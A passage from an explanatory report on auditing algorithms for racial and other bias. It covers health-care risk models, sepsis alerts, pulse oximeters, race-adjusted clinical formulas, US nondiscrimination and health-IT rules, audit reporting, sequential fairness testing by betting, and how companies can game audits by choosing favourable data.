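|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

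The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, including on measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Both findings hold because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. The paper suggests other causes, such as transport and work barriers, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

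An impact ratio would have suggested bias against white patients, although the model was biased against Black patients. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. These shares imply that about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients crossed it, an impact ratio of 0.63 for white patients. The model selected Black patients more often despite its bias because they were much sicker on average.

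Matching the audit population to the people served would not have helped either. The hospital could have tested the model on the patients it serves and still passed it, because the fault was in the outcome the model was built to predict.

#### How much the correction changed

According to the paper's abstract, remedying the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Readers often take this as the effect of retraining the model on a better label, but it comes from a simulation:

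1. Take a white patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it.
2. If the Black patient has more chronic conditions, swap them.
3. Repeat until the patients at the margin are equally ill.

The simulation uses illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which aren't known when a model makes its predictions. To test the effect of changing the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. This near-doubling is a better estimate than the simulation of what a vendor could achieve by changing the label.

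Replacing the cost model with the model of chronic conditions has a drawback for an organisation that mainly wants to save money. The patients the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those the chronic-conditions model ranked highest. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises, so total cost was a poor target even for the programmes' own purpose.

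Doctors' judgement did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. If doctors had instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

### The four steps of the bias playbook

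Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, turned this study and later work with hospitals and insurers into four steps:

1. **Inventory.** List every algorithm in use, including simple scoring rules, and make a senior person responsible for the list.
2. **Screen.** For each algorithm, write down the ideal target (what it should predict) and the actual target (what it does predict). Then check whether patients with the same score have the same level of the ideal target, whatever their group.
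3. **Retrain.** Train the model again on a label closer to the ideal target. If that is impossible, collect better data or stop using the model.
4. **Prevent.** Repeat the audits and document current and future models.

Hospitals can find forgotten algorithms by searching their electronic records for field names such as "score", "index" or "risk". The second step needs more judgement, as some of the playbook's examples show.

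| Use | Ideal target | Actual target | Why they can differ by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Clinic scheduling | Choosing to miss an appointment | Missing one for any reason | Some patients lack transport or time off work |
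| Predicting new disease | Getting the disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |
| Reading knee X-rays | Severity of arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss some causes of pain in underserved groups |

An auditor screens for this kind of bias by ranking patients by score, dividing them into bands and plotting the average of the ideal target in each band, with a separate line for each group. If the lines separate, patients in one group have to be sicker to get the same score.

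The decision a system informs determines which errors matter most. A care programme has few places, so giving one to a patient who doesn't need it takes it from someone who does. An emergency department can quickly reassess a patient it moved forward by mistake, but a patient with a heart attack may not survive a long wait. When Obermeyer and colleagues audited triage at an academic medical centre, they therefore focused on missed cases. Doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the existing system caught these much more often in white patients than in Black patients.

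The playbook warns that no automated check can reveal a wrong target, because someone has to say what the right one is. Once people have proposed candidate targets, software can help them choose. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool called AEquity on the health-cost problem with a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The paper reports that this was enough to identify the least biased of three outcomes: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. A tool like this can compare only outcomes that the hospital has already recorded.

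### Local validation

Local validation means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. The standard example of why it is needed is a model built into Epic's electronic health records software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

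At the alert threshold tested, Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures show how much a hospital's own results can differ from the vendor's. They don't describe the current version of the model, because Epic overhauled it in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

Performance can also vary within one organisation. Lyons and colleagues (2023) examined the Epic model at nine hospitals in a single network and found that it performed worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more coexisting illnesses. A hospital that mostly treats cancer patients should therefore not rely on results from a nearby general hospital.

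A hospital can turn a test like Michigan's into a bias audit by calculating the same figures for each group. A group that made up 10% of the sepsis cases there would have about 255 cases, enough to estimate the share that the model caught to within 6 percentage points.

Medical models, like the income models moved between US states, can lose fairness in a new place. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) corrected image-reading models to treat groups more equally on the original data, then tested them on data from elsewhere. The models that were fairest on the original data were often not the fairest on the new data.

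#### Diagnoses depend on who gets tested

A hospital knows that a patient has a disease only if someone looked for it. This resembles the lender's problem of unknown repayments, except that doctors test some of the patients the model does not flag. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and the model flags 60 of the 100 in each group. Doctors test everyone it flags, and some of the others because of their symptoms.

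| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged, tested and diagnosed | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged, but tested and diagnosed | 30 | 10 |
| Never diagnosed | 10 | 30 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60/90, or 67% | 60/70, or 86% |
| True sensitivity | 60% | 60% |

The model seems to work better for group B because doctors missed more of group B's cases. An auditor who trusted the records would report a performance gap in favour of the group that received worse care.

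Treatment creates another problem once the model is in use. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. A hospital can avoid this by first running the model silently, scoring current patients without showing staff the scores. To learn about the untested patients, the auditor can test a random sample of those the model cleared, if the test is safe and they agree. A cheaper option is to follow them for later diagnoses, deaths or emergency visits, although the auditor will lose track of patients who go elsewhere for care.

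### Devices that measure some groups less accurately

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much light passes through. Obermeyer and colleagues use it as an example of an algorithm with the right target but poor accuracy for one group, probably because developers calibrated it mainly on white patients.

In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of oxygen in arterial blood. Among patients whose oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92% to 96%, the true level was dangerously low (below 88%) for 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

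Suppose a hospital's model warns staff when a patient is likely to need oxygen, and both its input and the outcome it predicts come from the oximeter. If the reading is too high, the model predicts no problem and the record shows none, so the audit would find high accuracy in both groups. Reweighting the data or collecting a larger sample would not help, because every record contains the same error.

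The auditor needs a second measurement that does not share the fault, in this case the arterial blood test. Doctors order that test mostly for seriously ill patients, so the comparison may not apply to people on an ordinary ward. Skin tone affects the oximeter's light, and race is only a rough guide to skin tone. Hospitals that can should record skin tone on a standard scale for a sample of patients. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on more people with a wider range of skin tones.

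The description of the people served should list the devices that supply a model's inputs and flag any known to be less accurate for some patients.

### Whether race should be an input

US lenders may not use race to score applicants, but doctors have used it in clinical formulas for decades. The clearest case is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, which indicates how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. According to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), such an adjustment implies that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people, and could restrict their access to transplants.

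In the United States, adults generally start to build up waiting time for a kidney once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A white patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify. With an equation that includes race, a Black patient with the same blood test result would have an estimate of about 20.9 and would have to wait until their kidneys got worse. In 2021 the two main US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race.

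Other specialties have followed. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) reports that a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 against considering race in lung function tests, where adjusting for race had left lung disease undiagnosed in many Black patients. The general argument against such adjustments is that race is a social category and a crude stand-in for biology. A formula that treats a group's worse average health as normal can also make the effects of poverty or pollution look healthy.

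But removing race from a model's inputs can harm the patients this is meant to protect. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that including race may help a model predict the right target more accurately, and that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. Suppose patients in groups A and B have identical test results, but the true risk of a disease is 8% in group A and 12% in group B. Group B makes up a fifth of patients, and the hospital offers a scan to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%.

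| | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B | Who gets a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included, complete diagnoses | 8% | 12% | Group B |
| Race excluded, complete diagnoses | 8.8% | 8.8% | Nobody |
| Race included, half of group B's cases undiagnosed | 8% | 6% | Nobody |
| Race excluded, half of group B's cases undiagnosed | 7.6% | 7.6% | Nobody |

Including race in the model gets group B the scans it needs when diagnoses are complete. But if group B is underdiagnosed in the training data, the model learns that pattern and rates group B as lower risk than group A. Lowering the threshold to 7% would then give scans only to group A.

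Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the recorded outcome is right, which an auditor can investigate. The hospital should compare versions of the model with and without race against an outcome that depends little on access to care, such as deaths or a test given to everyone. If race improves the predictions, the hospital should then ask what race is standing in for. Kidney doctors, for example, can improve their estimates of kidney function without using race by measuring a second substance in the blood, cystatin C. A direct measurement like this is better where it exists, because it describes the individual patient rather than a group average.

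### Patients missing from the records

People who can't get care leave few medical records. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this affects even their preferred measures of health, since a patient has to show up before anyone can diagnose a chronic condition or take their blood pressure.

Some models base their predictions partly on how much health care a person uses. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These are irrelevant to strokes but show that a person uses a lot of health care, so the model may perform differently for people who use little. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) cites studies in which models predicting intensive care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse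 for people of lower socioeconomic status.

An audit of scored patients cannot measure the harm to people without a score. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods have diabetes, and the hospital has a recent blood test for 900 of them in the first and 600 in the second. Its model scores only people with a test and finds 80% of them in each neighbourhood. The audit would report 80% sensitivity in both, but the model finds 720 of the 1,000 people with diabetes in the first neighbourhood (72%) and 480 of the 1,000 in the second (48%).

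An insurer can find people missing from its claims data by checking its enrolment list, which includes members who made no claims. A hospital has no such list, so it has to compare its patients with local health surveys, death records or the patients of nearby free clinics. It should also treat "no data" as a separate category and count how many people in each group are in it. If the model gives a low score to anyone without recent tests, the hospital could contact some of these people directly, since a phone call is a small effort compared with the harm an undiagnosed illness can do.

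### Duties and guidance

#### Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every US hospital. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper scoring charts as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* summarises this as a duty to take steps to "identify and mitigate discrimination".

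The duty to search is weak because it depends on a tool's inputs. The cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have been on a hospital's list only because it used age and sex. Without those inputs, the hospital would have had no duty to list it, but the racial bias would have remained. The general ban still covers such a tool, but a hospital that looks only for protected inputs is unlikely to discover the bias.

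In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The court left the provision on decision tools in place, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2026) that the rest of the rule remains in force.

A second and possibly more important change came in July 2026, when HHS (2026) ended disparate impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The change took effect immediately, without a public comment period, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Private citizens have been unable to sue under those provisions since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander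 v. Sandoval*, so the provisions depended on federal enforcement.

Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and HHS may now pursue fewer cases against tools that are neutral on their face. But the regulations still require hospitals to identify and mitigate the risk of discrimination. A hospital would be unwise to stop its audits because of an enforcement policy that could change again.

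#### The end of the federal model card

Hospitals may also soon lose a source of information about the tools they buy. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, known as source attributes or a "model card". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the tool's funding source, intended use, use of demographic data, and descriptions of its training and test data. A proposal would abolish the card, which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal.

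The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies the software, finalised the abolition in October 2026 in a rule called HTI-5. The requirement ends on December 28, 2026, along with a duty on vendors to manage the risks of their tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The stated aims of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) are to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) puts the expected saving at $1.55 billion, but this figure covers the whole rule, most of which concerns other requirements.

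ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, and that the safety of algorithms should be left to the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' actual readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety. Their argument is stronger, because an auditor needs a description of the training data to compare a hospital's patients with the vendor's, even if a doctor treating patients has no use for one. Many decision tools also fall outside the FDA's review.

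Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and require them again with every update. The most valuable attributes for a bias audit are the outcome the model predicts, the makeup of the training and test data, and the results by group.

#### Accreditation

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published voluntary guidance on AI. It recommends that hospitals assess tools for risk and bias, find out whether the vendor tested them on data that represent the hospital's patients, and keep monitoring them in use. It does not specify an error measure or a maximum gap between patient groups. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models.

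### What local validation costs a small hospital

Many US hospitals use predictive models without checking them for local accuracy or bias. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyses a national survey from 2023, in which about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to make these checks.

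Validation takes about as much work at a small hospital as at a large one, but gives less precise results. A hypothetical small hospital might have 6,000 admissions a year, including 300 patients with sepsis, 30 of them from a smaller racial group. If a nurse needs 20 minutes to check a record and the audit requires 600 records, the work takes 200 hours, or five weeks full-time. If the model catches about 70% of sepsis cases, the hospital could reliably detect a difference in the share of cases missed between that group and other patients only if it was about 25 percentage points or more. Ten such hospitals pooling their data could detect a difference of about 8 points.

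Other checks need far fewer patients. A hospital can look for the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found by comparing how ill patients from different groups are when their scores are similar. Every patient provides information for this comparison. If the number of chronic conditions has a standard deviation of 2.5, about 55 patients from the smaller group and 500 others are enough to detect an average difference of one condition. The hospital can also ask the vendor which outcome its model predicts, which requires no patients.

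A small hospital should therefore do the cheap checks itself and share the expensive ones. It can join with hospitals that have similar patients, equipment and thresholds, or require the vendor to run the analysis on the hospital's records and provide the counts. HHS considers a hospital's size and resources when judging whether the hospital made reasonable efforts under Section 1557. This helps with legal risk but doesn't help a patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that health organisations have asked HHS for help evaluating AI tools. Public funding for regional testing would be a sensible response, since each small hospital otherwise pays for a result too imprecise to use.

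If neither sharing nor outside help is available, the hospital can still limit how much it relies on the model. A sepsis alert that only adds a warning to the usual checks does less harm when it fails than one that replaces them.

### An audit specification for health care

The audit should cover one model version, one use and one site or group of similar sites. The use determines which measure comes first.

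| Use | First measure, by group | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage and early warnings | Share of critical cases missed | Later diagnoses, deaths and transfers to intensive care |
| Places in a care programme | Illness at the same score | Chronic conditions, blood tests and emergency visits |
| Reading scans | Share of disease missed, separately for each type of scanner | Biopsies, follow-up scans and a random sample of cleared patients |
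| Clinic scheduling | Waiting time and lost appointments | Reasons for missed visits, including transport and work |
| Clinical formulas with race | Calibration with and without race | An outcome that depends little on access to care |

The audit should compare patients by race, sex, age, disability, language and type of insurance. Language and insurance are easy to overlook, but a patient who can't describe a symptom in English may get a lower triage score, and insurance affects which tests appear in the record.

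The hospital can carry out the audit in stages and stop at any of them:

1. **Before buying**, compare the model's actual target with the ideal one, and list the devices that supply its inputs. If the vendor won't name the outcome that the model predicts, the hospital should not buy it.
2. **On past records**, calculate the first measure for each group, then false alarms and calibration. Count the people in each group whom the model could not score.
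3. **In a silent run**, score live patients without showing staff the results. Past records often contain corrections and late test results that the model will not have at the bedside, so its performance may drop.
4. **In use**, record every flag, what staff did about it and how long the patient waited.

The last stage matters because staff can remove a gap between groups or add one. In Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, which is the approval of treatment in advance, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to Nonalgorithmic. If one group's requests went to review more often, its final approval rate could equal everyone else's while its treatment started later.

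## Reporting the result, acting on it and repeating the audit

A hospital or landlord that reads another organisation's audit needs to know whether the result applies to its own patients or tenants. Many published summaries give too little information to tell.

### What the report must state

A vendor might publish this invented summary:

> An independent audit of more than a million applications confirms that our tenant score is free of racial bias. The score passed the four-fifths test with an impact ratio of 0.95.

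The ratio could be correct, but a landlord can't tell from this whether the file included anyone with a housing voucher, which version and cut-off the auditor tested, or how the results varied between sites. The landlord company from the earlier examples could instead report its own audit as follows (these results are also invented).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Served population | 10,000 people scored at 20 buildings, including 1,500 with vouchers |
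| Audit population | All 10,000 for voucher status; the 9,200 who answered a question about race |
| Dates and version | January 1 to December 31, 2025; version 4.1, cut-off 60 |
| Unit | The whole company |
| Source of group data | Applicants' own answers, given before scoring |
| Recommended, by race | 184 of 368 in the smaller group (50%); 5,299 of 8,832 others (60%) |
| Impact ratio, by race | 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.92) |
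| Recommended, by voucher | 675 of 1,500 voucher holders (45%); 5,268 of 8,500 others (62%) |
| Impact ratio, by voucher | 0.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.77) |
| Excluded from the race results | 800 people who did not answer, of whom the score recommended 460 |
| Not tested | Disability, language, single buildings, missed rent, and people who left before scoring |
| Finding | The score recommends voucher holders much less often. It also recommends the smaller racial group less often, but the data do not settle whether that ratio is below 0.8. |

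The 800 missing answers add about as much uncertainty to the impact ratio as chance does. Suppose the smaller group makes up 8% of the people who did not answer, or 64 people, which is twice its share of those who did. The impact ratio would then range from 0.71 if none of the 64 were recommended to 0.96 if all of them were. Gerchick and colleagues, who studied the audits published under New York City's hiring law, recommend that auditors publish such ranges. They also recommend reporting selection rates for people whose group is unknown, which can narrow the ranges.

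Readers need the counts as well as the impact ratios so that they can recalculate the ratios, because auditors calculate them differently. A ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, yet 54% of the New York audits contained at least one ratio above 1 because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The report should also explain who did the work and on what terms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* would have auditors publish whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion, ideally with a statement about their independence. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, add the auditor's access to the system and how the company chose and paid the auditor. They scored, from 0 to 2, how fully 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models covered such items. The average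 was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and payment. These were not bias audits, but a bias audit is also hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know whether the vendor picked the records.

For a language model, the report needs to include the exact wording and layout of the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, followed up a finding that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. However, the models favoured whichever candidate was listed first, by as much as any demographic effect measured in the study. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake this order effect for racial bias.

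If the report gives a verdict, it should state the rule used to reach it. One auditor in New York declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. They also found new audits posted at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. Each report should have its own permanent address so that readers can compare audits.

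### Choosing a response to a disparity

To make sure someone acts on a poor result, the *Framework* calls for a named person or committee responsible for bias risks, with enough influence to get the product changed. The deployer should make that appointment before the audit, because a poor result could affect the decision.

The first step is to check the data. The landlord's system, for example, treats a missing income as zero. Suppose staff obtain the missing incomes and rescore everyone affected, and this adds 25 recommendations in the smaller group and 90 among other applicants. The two rates rise to 57% and 61%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.93. Staff have to correct the records of every group, or the correction will create a false improvement.

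If the gap remains, the right response depends on its cause.

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | The system predicts the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness | The new label may have its own bias |
| Change the cut-off for everyone | The current cut-off is stricter than the deployer needs | More wrong acceptances |
| Retrain or replace the model | Another model predicts about as well with a smaller gap | The gap may return among new applicants |
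| Limit the use | The system fails for a group or setting that staff can identify | People outside the system may wait longer |
| Add human review | Reviewers have relevant information that the system lacks | Reviewers may simply follow the score |
| Withdraw the system | No other response works, or the harm is severe | The method that replaces it may be worse |

Lowering the cut-off can improve one measure and worsen another. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the landlord lowers its cut-off so that 80% of other applicants are recommended instead of 60%. The smaller group's recommendation rate would rise from 50% to about 72%, and the impact ratio from 0.83 to 0.90. But the group's refusal rate would go from 1.25 times everyone else's to 1.39 times. The change may still be worth making, because fewer people in the group would be refused a home, but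 the company should report both ratios.

The deployer's search for a less discriminatory model matters because outsiders can rarely carry one out. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* points out that a person who alleges discrimination might have to train a better model to prove that one exists, which few rejected tenants could do.

The company also needs to compare outcomes with and without the score before withdrawing it. If letting agents working without the score would recommend 40% of the smaller group and 60% of other applicants, withdrawing it would widen the gap. While the company investigates, it could stop automatically refusing voucher holders and have staff assess those applications using the tenant's share of the rent.

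### The dispute over treating groups differently

A deployer could close almost any gap by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but US law restricts this in hiring and promotion. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Court found that the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

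The Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. Dropping an irrelevant input for all future applicants is therefore much safer legally than changing the results of people already scored. The law is less settled on how far a company may go in choosing between two models because of their racial gaps.

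The ethical disagreement depends partly on whether the score means the same thing for both groups. In the earlier invented figures, voucher holders who scored 500 to 549 missed rent as often as other tenants who scored 600 to 649. A lower cut-off for voucher holders, unlike a single cut-off, would then treat equal risks equally. Federal law doesn't prevent a landlord from setting a lower cut-off for them.

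If a score is equally accurate for both groups, setting a lower cut-off for one means accepting riskier applicants from that group. Supporters of separate cut-offs argue that the difference in risk often results from past exclusion, and that using the same cut-off for everyone would prolong it. Opponents reply that an applicant refused under the higher cut-off did not cause that exclusion and should not be disadvantaged because of it. An auditor cannot settle this argument but can check calibration for each group to establish whether a separate cut-off would correct an error in the score or override an accurate score.

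### Events that should trigger a new audit

Staufer and colleagues recommend that a report state in advance what would make its results obsolete, such as substantial retraining, a new component or a different setting.

| Event | Why the old result may not hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New site | Its applicants or patients may differ | Test local records, or run the system silently first |
| Changed applicant mix | Selection rates are averages over the applicants | Compare the mix every quarter |
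| Model update or new data source | The same person may get a different score | Run stored applications through both versions |
| New threshold | A gap can be small at one cut-off and large at another | Recalculate from the stored scores |
| New use, such as setting deposits | The harm and the relevant outcome may differ | Write a new description and start again |
| New rules for overrides | Final decisions may change although scores do not | Test final decisions |
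| Serious complaint | It may involve a group that nobody tested | Check the files of similar applicants |

The landlord can set a numerical threshold for "changed applicant mix". The smaller group's rate is 50% and the rate for others is 60%, so a fall of 2 percentage points in the smaller group's rate would bring the impact ratio down to 0.80. If the score recommends 80% of high-income applicants and 40% of low-income ones, the rate would fall that far if 5% of the group's applicants, about 18 people a year, moved from the high band to the low one. Even a small change in applicants could therefore require a new audit.

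The company should also set a deadline for the next audit, because it may fail to notice a gradual change. The new audit needs new data. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports.

### Why monthly significance tests raise false alarms

A company might monitor its system by running an ordinary significance test every month. With separate monthly samples and a 5% significance level, a system that treats the groups equally would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year.

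Adding each month's records to the earlier ones lowers the chance of a false alarm because the monthly results then overlap, but the chance is still about 20% after 12 tests. It keeps rising, and an auditor who never stopped testing would eventually get a false alarm from any fair system. The 5% guarantee holds only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and tests once.

To correct for repeated testing, an auditor could make each monthly test stricter than the last, for example by starting at a significance level of 2.5% and halving it each time. By the twelfth month the level would be about 0.001%, so the test would miss most gaps that appeared late in the year.

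### Auditing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that an auditor can check after every applicant. An imaginary gambler bets that the system treats two groups differently. If the system is fair, she can't expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence against it. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next results, choose a stake λ between −1 and 1.
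3. Take one applicant from each group. Write Y₀ and Y₁ for their results, with 1 for a recommendation and 0 for a refusal.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁).
5. Raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a significance level α of 5%. Otherwise, return to step 2.

When both groups have the same recommendation rate, Y₀ − Y₁ averages zero, so each bet leaves the expected wealth unchanged. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the auditor checks or when they stop.

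Suppose the landlord's auditor sets λ at 0.2, with Y₀ for an applicant outside the smaller group and Y₁ for one inside it.

| Pair | Y₀ | Y₁ | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.38 |

With true rates of 60% and 50%, the gambler wins 30% of her bets, loses 20% and breaks even on the rest. After 300 pairs she would typically have 90 wins and 60 losses, and a wealth of 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5. The company scores about 33 people from the smaller group a month, so the alarm would come after about nine months. The auditor could roughly halve the wait by comparing each person from the smaller group with the average result of the 24 or so other applicants scored in the same period, because an average varies less than one person's result.

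A gambler who kept her stake λ at 0.2 during 400 pairs of equal treatment would lose about 98% of her wealth and then need more than twice as long to detect a new gap. Chugg and colleagues set the stake with a formula based on past results, so she bets little while the groups look equal. They prove that a later gap will eventually trigger the alarm if it persists, but a temporary one may not.

"Auditing Fairness by Betting" compares a betting-based test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. The betting-based test nearly always detected the unfair models fastest for a given rate of false alarms. Ordinary tests that were not corrected for repetition were occasionally faster, but only when they raised false alarms more than half the time. The betting-based method can also test whether a gap exceeds a set tolerance, and can reweight records if the auditor's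 sample does not match the population served.

Betting still requires data. When the gap is half as large, the expected wait for an alarm is about four times as long, so an alarm for a single building could take many years. To audit error rates, the auditor also has to wait for the outcomes. The company should start a new game with each version of the score, because evidence against an old version is of little use in judging its replacement.

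### Whether audits change practice

Facial analysis provides some of the clearest evidence that a public audit can improve a product. In 2018, the study Gender Shades reported that products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women much more often than that of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within about seven months. In Microsoft's product, the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

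In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) then tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served of four groups defined by sex and skin tone.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier public audit of sex classification | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gap in classifying sex | 0.25 points | 0.50 points | 19.10 points |
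| Gap in estimating age | 29.47 points | 29.10 points | 11.21 points |

The companies that had faced an audit had almost no gap on the task it covered but a very large one on another. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 80 people and three companies, but it fits the idea that companies fix what auditors measure. Auditors should therefore vary the tasks and groups from one audit to the next and keep some test records secret.

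Such effects are not typical. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some led to consequences such as a redesigned product or a new policy. Legal mandates don't guarantee an effect either. *Auditing Work* concludes from its interviews that New York's law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

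An audit may work better if it covers a company's procedures as well as its results. Raji and colleagues cite tax studies from Australia and Malaysia in which officials examined how companies prepared their accounts, and the companies then paid more of the tax they owed. The equivalent in a bias audit would be to check how a vendor tests each update before release. This approach is untested for AI and may not work as well, because a tax authority has far more power over a company than most auditors do.

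### Gaming the audit

Critics say that a company can often get the result it wants by choosing the data. Suppose the landlord could audit genuine records from any one month of 2025. With about 33 applicants from the smaller group each month, chance alone moves the measured gap by around 9 percentage points. The most favorable of the 12 months would typically show the smaller group ahead by about 4 points, although the true gap is 10 points against it.

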